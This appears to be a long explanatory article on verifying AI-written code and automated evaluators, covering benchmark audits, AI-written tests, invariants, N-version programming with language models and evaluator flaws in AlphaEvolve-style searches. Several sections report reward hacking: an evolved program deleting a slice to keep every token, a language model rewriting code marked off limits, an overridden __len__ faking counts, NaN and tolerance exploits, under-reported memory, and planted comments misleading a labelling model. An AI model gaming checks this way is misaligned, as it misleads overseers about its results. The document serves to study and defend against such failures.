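OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken (27.4%). A separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little and so accept incomplete fixes, but this was the main problem in only 4.1% of tasks in the first review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. The true share of tasks with this problem may be higher, because the audit began with an automatic filter that looked partly at failed attempts, and a test that wrongly passes a patch leaves no failure to investigate.

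*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for overly strict tests in both benchmarks. The method flagged a task if both models, given its description and tests, predicted that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. It also caught 89% of the tasks known to have overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be sound.

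Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests in the flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed. This time 61% passed, though some of those were probably wrong patches that the looser tests didn't catch. When the model loosened tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed too. The difference is good evidence that the flagged tests were rejecting correct work, but it does not show exactly how much.

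### When AI agents write the tests

Agents often write tests to check their own patches, but these tests can accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 combinations of model and software write tests for 619 tasks. After screening out tasks whose official tests looked weak or too strict, they ran the newly written tests on 82,579 patches that the benchmarks' official tests had already classified as right or wrong.

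Tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, the highest share, which implies a false-pass rate of at most 11.4%. But they accepted only 50.2% of the right ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected fewer of the wrong patches (74.1%) but accepted more of the right ones (76.5%). Lu and colleagues also counted the tasks in which a set of tests detected the original bug, accepted the developers' fix and correctly accepted or rejected every other patch. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share, at 9.2% of tasks.

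A high rejection rate is therefore easy to misread, because a test that fails every patch also rejects all the wrong ones. An agent that relies on overly strict tests may discard a sound patch, or change it to meet a requirement that nobody had.

### What maintainers would merge

Code can do what a task asks and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency.

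The adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had already merged. The analysis treats 68% as the best achievable score, so an AI system with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. Only the patches in the second group passed the tests without working. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human contributors normally can. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so more recent agents may do better.

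The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. Aggarwal and Hu's figure of 61% is much higher, but it covers only tasks already suspected of having overly strict tests. A sample of 27 tasks is also too small to rule out a rate of 15% across the benchmark.

Rejections in everyday projects are even harder to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 pull requests that researchers inspected by hand, notes that rejections can come from workflow constraints or from decisions that reviewers never explained. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. The maintainers' verdict on half of the passing patches therefore measures how much work remained before a project would accept them. The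 estimates of 11% to 20% from Wang and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues are a better guide to the share of passing patches that malfunction, though they apply to tests that the agents could not see while they worked.

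## What invariants and comparison with a reference program show

A unit test specifies the exact output for one input. For example, a sorting program given [3, 1, 3] must return [1, 3, 3]. An invariant is a property that the output must have for every input, such as being in ascending order. A computer can check an invariant on inputs that no person has looked at, because nobody has to work out the right answers in advance. But a program can satisfy an invariant and still be wrong in ways that the invariant doesn't cover.

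The program that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule about order, and a second invariant has to be worded carefully to close the gap. Requiring only the right length allows [0, 0, 0]. If the output must also contain the same values, a program could still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 3]. The full check counts each item:

```python
from collections import Counter

def valid_sort(before, after):
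    in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(after, after[1:]))
    same_items = Counter(before) == Counter(after)
    return in_order and same_items
```

For a list of whole numbers, only one output passes both checks, so the two invariants together form a complete specification, which is unusual. The faulty leap-year program satisfies the invariant "every leap year is divisible by 4" for all years but is still wrong about 1900.

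### Sampling, enforcing and proving an invariant

In *property-based testing*, a tool generates many random inputs, runs the program on each and checks the invariant. If the inputs resemble those in real use, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often the program breaks the invariant. Running the tests takes little compute, and most of the effort goes into finding a good invariant and generating suitable inputs. For example, random lists of ten 64-bit numbers almost never contain a repeated number, so a sorting program that wrongly drops repeats would pass a million such tests.

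An *assertion* is a check inside the program that runs on real inputs. If `valid_sort` passes, that output is right, whatever faults the program contains. If it fails, the program usually stops, which is better than a wrong answer in a payroll system but may be no better in an aircraft. Assertions also take time on every run. Checking the order of a million items takes about a million comparisons, while sorting them takes roughly 20 million. Programmers often switch assertions off in released software to save this time, which leaves the outputs in real use unchecked.

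A proof covers every input. The form that takes the least work is a type system, in which a programmer declares, for example, that a function returns a list of whole numbers, and the compiler rejects any code that could return text instead. This takes little work beyond writing the declarations, but most types express only simple properties, so a function that wrongly returns an empty list would still pass this check.

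*Static verification* can prove richer properties without running the program. For a program that sorts by inserting items one at a time into their proper places, the invariant is that after *k* steps the first *k* items are in order and the whole list still contains the original items. It holds before the first step, and each step preserves it, so it holds at the end, when *k* is the length of the list. A verifier can check this argument, but someone usually has to supply the invariant, and for a large program the proof can take more work than the code. The result also depends on the correctness of the verifier and of the compiler that turns the verified code into machine instructions.

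### A compression program that kept everything

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how one missing invariant can affect an evolutionary search. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache. For long prompts this cache can take up as much memory as the model itself, so engineers look for rules that discard the less useful tokens. The team searched for such rules with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each candidate program scored the tokens and chose which to keep. The evaluator measured how well a model answered questions from RULER, a benchmark of long prompts, using only the tokens kept.

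The researchers made four runs of 500 rounds each and tested the best programs with instructions to discard 88% of the tokens, which would leave 491 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt. Two of the programs scored 95.6, almost matching the 95.7 that the model scored with its full cache. These scores were suspiciously good, so the researchers checked which tokens the programs had kept and found that they had discarded none.

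The cause was a deletion of five characters:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # the k highest-scoring tokens
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # every token
```

The function `argpartition` rearranges the whole list so that the *k* best tokens come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those. Without `[-k:]`, the program returns every token. The evaluator took the returned list as the tokens to keep and never compared its length with the budget, so keeping every token earned the highest score in the search.

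Poudel and colleagues added the missing one-line check, restored the five characters in both programs and ran the full benchmark again. The scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. The better program scored slightly below the 69.2 of ChunkKV, an existing method designed by people. The two runs without cheating had produced programs that scored 28.9 and 20.6. None of the four programs therefore improved on ChunkKV, although the search had appeared to produce a near-perfect result without the check.

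The strengthened rules also require that every listed token exist and that none be listed twice. Otherwise, a program could meet the budget by listing the first token 491 times. The rules do not require the program to choose tokens well. A program that keeps the first 491 tokens of every prompt satisfies every rule, and only its score would show that it is useless.

The rules are looser for programs that keep whole blocks of 20 tokens, because their total rarely matches the budget exactly. The stated rules require that the kept tokens exist and be distinct, that there be at least one, and that every prompt in a batch keep the same number. A program that kept every token would meet all these conditions. Preventing this therefore depends on the code that selects the blocks staying unaltered, unless the evaluator also limits the total.

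Relying on code to stay unaltered failed in another of the study's runs, which lasted 1,500 rounds. The search was supposed to change only the scoring formula, and comments in the file marked the selection code as off limits. By round 1,073 the best program had a genuine formula that scored 90.70 with 83% of the tokens discarded. At round 1,264 a program scoring 95.61 replaced it. In that program, the language model had rewritten the selection code and removed the same five characters.

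OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers. It applied edits anywhere in the file, and its standard prompt contained no instruction to the language model that any part was off limits. Poudel and colleagues discarded the winning program and reported the one from round 1,073 instead. In one appendix they list the length check among the rules for this run, but in another they attribute the failure to a rule that the evaluator did not enforce. The second account is more plausible, since a working length check would have rejected the program. They propose making OpenEvolve refuse edits outside the permitted region and having the evaluator check for programs that keep everything.

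They also treat output that breaks a rule as invalid and give it no quality score. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* instead recommends that AlphaEvolve users turn even hard limits into penalties that shrink as a candidate gets closer to meeting them. Like partial credit for unit tests, this guides the search, but the penalty has to outweigh whatever the violation gains. With a penalty of 20 points, the program that kept everything would still have scored 75.6, above the 68.2 achieved without breaking the rule. The penalty of 10,000 that Google Cloud suggests elsewhere on the page would have been more than enough. A developer can use these penalties during the search and still apply the strict rule to the final program.

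### Comparing two programs

Differential testing uses a second program to supply the expected results, so nobody has to list them. Python's standard library has a leap-year function, and a short loop can compare it with the faulty one for every year from 1 to 9999. The two functions disagree on 75 years, beginning with 100, 200 and 300. The tester can find the fault this way without first suspecting that century years are special.

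If the two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, unless the specification allows both outputs. Matching outputs are weaker evidence, because comparison can't reveal a fault that makes both programs give the same wrong output.

*Formal equivalence checking* replaces the sample of inputs with a proof. For a simple circuit with no memory, it works as follows:

1. The checker connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs.
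2. It adds a final output that is 1 if any output of the old circuit differs from the matching output of the new one, and 0 otherwise.
3. A solver searches for an input that makes the final output 1. It either finds one, which engineers can use to reproduce the fault, or proves that none exists. On a hard circuit it may also run out of time.

This method suits changes to computer chips. Novikov and colleagues describe how AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU, a chip for running AI models. The circuit helps to multiply matrices, and engineers had already optimised it heavily. The new design had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that it still worked. Google's announcement does not name these methods, but equivalence checking suits the task well because the old circuit defines exactly what the new one must do.

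A circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers shows how a bit can be unnecessary. The sum is at most 15 + 15 = 30, which fits in five bits. If the old circuit also computes a sixth bit, that bit is always 0 and the new circuit can omit it. A computer can check that the two circuits agree by trying all 256 pairs of inputs. Two 32-bit numbers have too many pairs to try, so the solver has to analyze the structure of the circuits instead. Multiplication circuits are notoriously difficult for such solvers.

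Some bits are unnecessary only because of how the rest of the chip uses the circuit. For example, if the adder never receives a number above 7, the sum fits in four bits. The smaller circuit then matches the old one only for those inputs, so the engineers must state this limit and make sure the rest of the chip stays within it.

An equivalence proof, unlike a human review, does not depend on anyone finding the design intuitive. In a later account by Google DeepMind (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes an AlphaEvolve circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. The account leaves out how engineers checked the circuit.

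### When the reference is missing or wrong

A program equivalent to a faulty reference program has the same faults. A Rust version of Bun that behaved exactly like the last Zig version would have kept all 128 bugs that Sumner lists as fixed. Each fix makes the two versions behave differently because the reference is wrong, so someone has to examine the differences and decide which version is right.

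A program that does something new has no predecessor to compare it with. Sometimes a developer can write a slow but obvious version, for example one that tries every possibility, and compare the two programs' outputs on small inputs. This leaves large inputs unchecked, which matters when a search in AlphaEvolve's generaliser mode is meant to produce one program that works for every size *n*.

Another approach is to have several people write the program separately. In *N-version programming*, a system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's answer. Its supporters also saw it as a way to test programs with little effort, because engineers could run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and take the answer as correct whenever the versions agreed. Both uses depend on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

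### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for part of a missile-defence system and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate 15 geometrical conditions and determine whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 27 programs did.

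The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs. For each input they compared 241 yes-or-no results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project. Any difference counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs.

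To find how many joint failures to expect by chance, let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which program *i* failed. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). Call this P₀, and let P₁ be the probability that exactly one program fails. The expected number of joint failures in a million tests is then

1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁) ≈ 126.

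The observed number was ten times the expected number. The standard deviation under independence is about √126, or 11.2, so the result is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, which is too far for chance to explain.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the average pair. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together about 0.3 times in a million tests. They failed together 323 times, so version 20 failed on every input that version 8 did. Since each result is only yes or no, two programs that get the same result wrong give the same answer, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

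The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with rounded numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification.

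Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors have nothing unusual in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But they fail together on 1% of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

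The experiment covered one problem, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures suggest, not that it is useless. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

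Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish that life-critical programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion runs. By the rule of three, confirming that rate directly would take about 30 billion tests without a joint failure.

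### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI agents have removed the main practical obstacle to N-version programming, the cost of writing the same program several times. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which ran 23 language models in total. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests.

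Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The excess is smaller than in 1986, but in 121 of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that failed at all, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In most of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems.

The most common mistake, which many programs made, was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Having the model write the program in a different language does not correct this mistake.

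Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. It allowed two ways of comparing angles, which give different answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The reference program used one, and Ron and colleagues counted programs as wrong if they used the other.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million tests for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and in most groups that included it, two sound programs outvoted it. A total of 11,844 groups never failed, and 10,296 of these contained at least two programs that never failed on their own. The experiment is good evidence that voting protects against an occasional bad program, but it gives much less support for trusting an answer merely because three AI-written programs agree on it.

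Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems of intermediate difficulty. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. The share rose to 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where checking against a second program would be most useful.

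Majority votes among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, voting produced only 24% of the improvement expected from independent failures. Asking the models to reason step by step or to be creative made little difference, so using different models is a better way to get varied programs than using different prompts.

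Models also often make the same mistakes outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes alone did not show which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

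It is unclear whether better models will make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures, although repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

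## What an evaluator's score shows

An evaluator scores programs and also guides the search that produces them. A flaw in the evaluator therefore does more damage than a flaw in a test written for a finished program. It lets bad programs through and leads the search to produce more of them.

Suppose that one change in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring code. Someone who scores a single finished program will probably never encounter the flaw. But a run of AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs, and among 30,000 the chance that at least one exploits the flaw is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. One such program is enough, because its high score makes it likely to be chosen as a parent of later programs. Reward hacking can arise this way even if the language model proposes changes at random.

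Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking as a frequent failure in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, their study of 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. One participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

How much a high score shows depends on what the evaluator computes. The evaluator may check an object exactly, measure a program's performance on sample workloads, or take its score from another model.

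### Exact checks

Strassen's method, published in 1969, multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications of numbers instead of the usual eight. Let the first matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second have rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top-left entry of the product should be ae + bg. Strassen's method computes it from four of its seven products:

(a + d)(e + h) + d(g − e) − (a + b)h + (b − d)(g + h)

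Multiplying out the brackets gives twelve terms. Ten of them cancel in pairs, leaving ae + bg. A program can check the other three entries in the same way, as well as much larger schemes generated by a search. The letters stand for any numbers, so the calculation covers every pair of matrices. It does not show whether a scheme with fewer multiplications exists.

Bhan, Nobili and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve on a problem with an equally definite check. The aim is to put as many 1s as possible into a grid of 0s and 1s without any three rows and three columns having 1s at all nine crossings. A program can check a grid with 11 rows and 21 columns in a moment by examining all 165 × 1,330 = 219,450 combinations. The best grid of this size had 116 ones, which proves that 116 is possible. Other mathematicians had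 already proved that no grid of this size can have more, so 116 is the exact maximum. The researchers found the exact maximum for three sizes in this way and lower bounds for 41 others, at a cost of less than $30 each.

The search also covered seven sizes whose maximum was already known. It reached the maximum for four and fell short for the other three. A valid grid with a high score may therefore still be some way below the maximum.

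Only the number of 1s in a valid grid is a mathematical result. The evaluator's score also included bonuses that help the search. It multiplied the number of 1s by four if a grid beat the best so far and by two if it equalled it, so the same grid of 116 ones could score 464 the first time and 232 the next. The evaluator also gave up to half a point for a second grid that was allowed to break the rule.

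Two of the seven winning programs that Bhan and colleagues published do little more than print a stored grid. This isn't cheating here, because the user wants only the grid, but it would be if the user wanted a general program.

Even an exact check can fail if the evaluator's code relies on the candidate program for part of the calculation. One of the mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study reported that a program had defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In Python this takes three lines:

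```python
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

If the evaluator uses Python's `len` function to count the points in an answer, a program can return a custom list that holds three points but whose length method returns a million. This works even though AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function. A safer evaluator would have the program write its answer to a file as plain numbers, then read the file in a separate process and count the numbers itself.

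### Rounding and tolerance

Two circles with radii 0.1 and 0.2 whose centres are 0.3 apart touch without overlapping. But computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and Python gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. A strict check would therefore report an overlap. Programmers usually allow a small tolerance to avoid this, and a search for the highest score will probably produce circles that overlap by as much as the tolerance allows.

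A common benchmark is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Suppose an evaluator accepts overlaps of up to *t*. A program can then take any valid packing and add *t*/2 to every radius, which raises the sum by 13*t* without making any two circles overlap by more than *t*.

The evaluator's tolerance can matter because the best results are so close together. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports a sum of 2.63599 for its own system and 2.6358 for AlphaEvolve, a difference of 0.00019. A tolerance of 0.00002 would allow a sum 0.00026 higher, which is more than that difference. A comparison this close is meaningful only if both packings pass the same strict check, though this does not mean that the newer result came from a loose tolerance.

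Exact arithmetic provides one. Every ordinary number that a computer stores in this format is exactly equal to a fraction, so a program can convert the numbers and compare them without any rounding:

```python
from fractions import Fraction

def separate(x1, y1, r1, x2, y2, r2):
    x1, y1, r1, x2, y2, r2 = map(Fraction, (x1, y1, r1, x2, y2, r2))
    return (x1 - x2)**2 + (y1 - y2)**2 >= (r1 + r2)**2
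```

Comparing squares avoids square roots, which would bring the rounding back. The function must return True for all 325 pairs of circles. The program must also check that every radius is positive and that every circle lies inside the square. If a packing fails by a tiny margin, the user can shrink the circles. For example, if no overlap exceeds 10^−9 and no circle crosses a side by more than that, subtracting 10^−9 from every radius makes the packing valid. This lowers the sum of the radii by only 2.6 × 10^−8, and the new sum is certain.

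The conversion also blocks a more serious exploit. Computers use NaN ("not a number") for the results of undefined operations. Every less-than comparison with NaN is false, so an evaluator that rejects circles only when the distance between them is less than the sum of their radii will accept circles with NaN as their coordinates. Converting NaN to a `Fraction` raises an error instead. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, lists "floating-point edge cases" among the ways programs can get artificially high scores.

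Shrinking does not help when the claim is an exact equation. For example, no combination of two cubes, each the cube of an expression such as x + 2y, is exactly equal to 3x²y. But two cubes can come as close as one likes:

((x + ty)³ − x³) / t = 3x²y + 3txy² + t²y³

With *t* = 0.000001, the larger of the two unwanted terms has a coefficient of 0.000003. An evaluator with a tolerance of 0.00001 would accept this as a solution, although no exact solution exists. The same problem can arise in matrix multiplication, where for some sizes an approximate scheme can use fewer multiplications than any exact one. To turn a numerical result into a proof, someone has to replace its coefficients with exact values, often nearby simple fractions, and multiply everything out again.

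### Speeding up the checker

Some exact checks are so slow that they limit the search. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) describe a case in which AlphaEvolve also improved the checker. They were studying MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into four sets so that as many links as possible join different sets. Earlier researchers had proved that guaranteeing a solution within a factor of 0.9883 of the best is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to do it. The new work lowered that factor to 0.987.

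The proof depends on a gadget, a small network that converts part of a problem already known to be hard into part of a MAX-4-CUT problem. An existing argument turns any gadget with the right properties into a theorem about networks of every size, so AlphaEvolve only had to find a better gadget. The one it found has 19 nodes, and some links have 1,429 times the weight of others.

There are 4^19, or about 275 billion, ways to divide 19 nodes among four sets. AlphaEvolve produced a checker that was 10,000 times faster than the original, enough to cut a three-hour check to about a second. Part of the gain came from *branch and bound*, a technique that skips a group of cases after calculating that none of them can affect the answer. If that calculation is wrong, the checker may skip a case that disqualifies a gadget.

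Nagda and colleagues say they verified the final gadgets with the original brute-force algorithm. This check should have caught any gadget that the fast checker had wrongly accepted. If the fast checker had wrongly rejected one, the search might have missed a better result, but the theorem would still be true, because it does not claim that the gadget is the best possible. The theorem depends on the original checker and the argument about gadgets, but not on the code that AlphaEvolve wrote. The only evidence that the final check was done is the researchers' own account, but anyone with the gadget's weights could repeat the check.

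### Measurements on sample workloads

A data-centre scheduler decides which machines run which jobs. No certificate can show that it will make good decisions next month, so an evaluator usually replays a record of past jobs and measures the cost or the wasted capacity. A high score shows that the program did well on those jobs under those conditions. Expecting the same in use means assuming that future jobs will be similar and that any simulator the evaluator used behaves like the real system.

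Cheng and colleagues mostly used simulators, because a real system's code is often too large to fit in a language model's prompt and testing every candidate on the real system would take too long. They consider it an open problem to simulate complex systems accurately with little compute.

The choice of workloads can change which program looks best. In *VULCAN* (2027), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues compared 17 existing rules for deciding what a full cache should discard, using 106 recorded workloads, each from a different customer. No rule came first on even half of the workloads, and the leading rules changed with the size of the cache.

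Cheng and colleagues argue that this area suits automated search partly because it is easy to check that a faster system still does its job. An evaluator can confirm, for example, that a load balancer has scheduled every task it received. Such checks may well be easy to write, but someone has to think of them first.

Dwivedula and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they had Claude Opus 4.5 evolve cache rules for 50 rounds. A rule can store information about each cached object, such as when a program last used it, but it must report how much memory this takes so that the simulator can subtract it from the space available. Evolved rules reported 16 bytes per object but used up to 40, so the simulator let the cache hold more objects than would really fit.

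The advantage shrinks as objects get larger. With 100-byte objects, the simulator counts 116 bytes for each object when it really needs 140, so the cache holds 21% more objects than it should. With 4,096-byte objects, it holds only 0.6% more.

The evolved rules appeared to beat FIFO, which discards the oldest object, by 3% to 5.1%. Dwivedula and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the under-reported memory, but they do not say how much. The main text says that several rules had this fault, but the appendix says that all fifty did. The main text puts the best rule's improvement at 1.2% to 13.66% after manual correction. Removing an unfair advantage should not raise the top figure, so the two ranges probably come from different runs or measures, and subtracting one from the other would not give the size of the false gain.

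In a second trial, the AI agent Claude Code wrote ten cache rules. One of them could free the same piece of memory twice, a fault that can crash a program. The simulator has two ways of removing objects, and the evaluator used only one. The fault was in the other, so the rule still got a good score.

A measurement can also be too short. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a experiment published in 2002 by Bird and Layzell, who tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors that engineers would normally use. The evaluator sampled the output for two milliseconds, enough for 50 cycles. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers that were steady enough over two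 milliseconds to earn a high score.

### Gains that shrink on new data

A score can also be too high when no program has exploited a flaw. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. The probes were meant to flag prompts from people seeking help with cyberattacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs, and the researchers then tested the winning design on prompts that the search had not used.

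| Result on test prompts | Starting design | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% |
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.88% | 4.76% |
| Attacks missed in prompts from an automated search | 43.39% | 27.61% |
| Attacks missed in prompts using known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 11.28% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.0% | 1.72% |

When the researchers compared the two designs on resampled results, the evolved one had the lower error more than 96% of the time, though the gain was smaller than the scores during the search had suggested. The evolved design performed about as well as the best designs people had developed in the same project.

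Kramár and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise. Training a probe starts from random numbers, and some starting points happen to score well with the evaluator. A search that keeps the highest scores therefore keeps some lucky results along with the good designs. Differences between the search and the test may also contribute, because the test deliberately used different prompts and the search weighted errors somewhat differently.

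The search's score also left out jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and false alarms on long prompts. The evolved design was worse than the starting one on known jailbreaks and on ordinary long prompts, as one would expect if the search gave up performance it did not measure. The evidence is not conclusive, since the design did better on attacks from an automated search, and false alarms doubled from 3.28% to 6.56% in one set of conversations that the score did not explicitly leave out.

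The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to look for prompts that would get past the safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and some prompts scored well because they were so long that they crashed the server. Counting a missing response as a failure largely solved the problem.

### Scores from another model

Some qualities, such as which skills a puzzle requires or whether an answer is harmful, are hard to measure with a formula, so developers may use a trained classifier or a language model as the judge. A high score shows only that the judge rated the artefact highly. How strong this evidence is depends on how accurate the judge is with similar material, and a search may produce material unlike anything the judge has been tested on.

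Dharna and colleagues describe two such failures. One occurred in a project by Pourcel and colleagues that aimed to collect programming puzzles for as many combinations of skills as possible. A language model wrote the puzzles, and a second model labelled the skills that each one required. In a trial that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments to simple code, listing advanced skills unrelated to it. The second model copied the lists into its labels, so the collection looked far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments before the second model saw the code.

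The other project, by Samvelyan and colleagues, used evolutionary search to find prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. The score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier misclassified safe answers as unsafe, and the collection of saved prompts filled up with ones that did not work. The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compared answers with one another, which Samvelyan says was more resistant to such errors.

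The puzzle labeller went wrong because its input included comments it did not need, so the researchers could remove them. The safety judge's errors came from the material it had to assess, which could not be removed. A different judge may make fewer mistakes, but a search can look for its remaining mistakes too. Dharna and colleagues give no error rates from before or after either fix, so it is unclear how well the fixes worked.

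### Do the defences work?

Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to test the winning program on held-out data. The probe results gave a more realistic estimate of the gain and revealed what had got worse. But a held-out test can only expose faults that behave differently on the new data. Rules that under-report their memory use will have the same unfair advantage on every workload in that simulator, and an altered `len` will give a false count whatever the problem. Finding such faults requires using a different evaluator or inspecting the program.

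Another defence is to limit what the search may change. Google Cloud recommends confirming that all code outside the marked section is unchanged, which would have stopped the cache-compression program that rewrote its own selection code. This check would not catch the altered `len`, because a program can define it inside the marked section. Google Cloud also recommends rejecting programs that use certain powerful Python functions and keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see.

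Dwivedula and colleagues found that a very strict limit on evolved cache code removed the faults but also nearly all the benefit. An existing rule chose eight objects that the cache might discard, and the evolved code could only choose which of the eight to discard. None of the evolved rules broke the simulator's requirements or had memory faults. But the best one built on LRU, a standard rule that discards whatever has gone unused for longest, beat FIFO by 0.05% to 7.76%, while LRU alone beat it by 0.04% to 7.53%. The best rule built on FIFO improved on it by no more than 0.19%.

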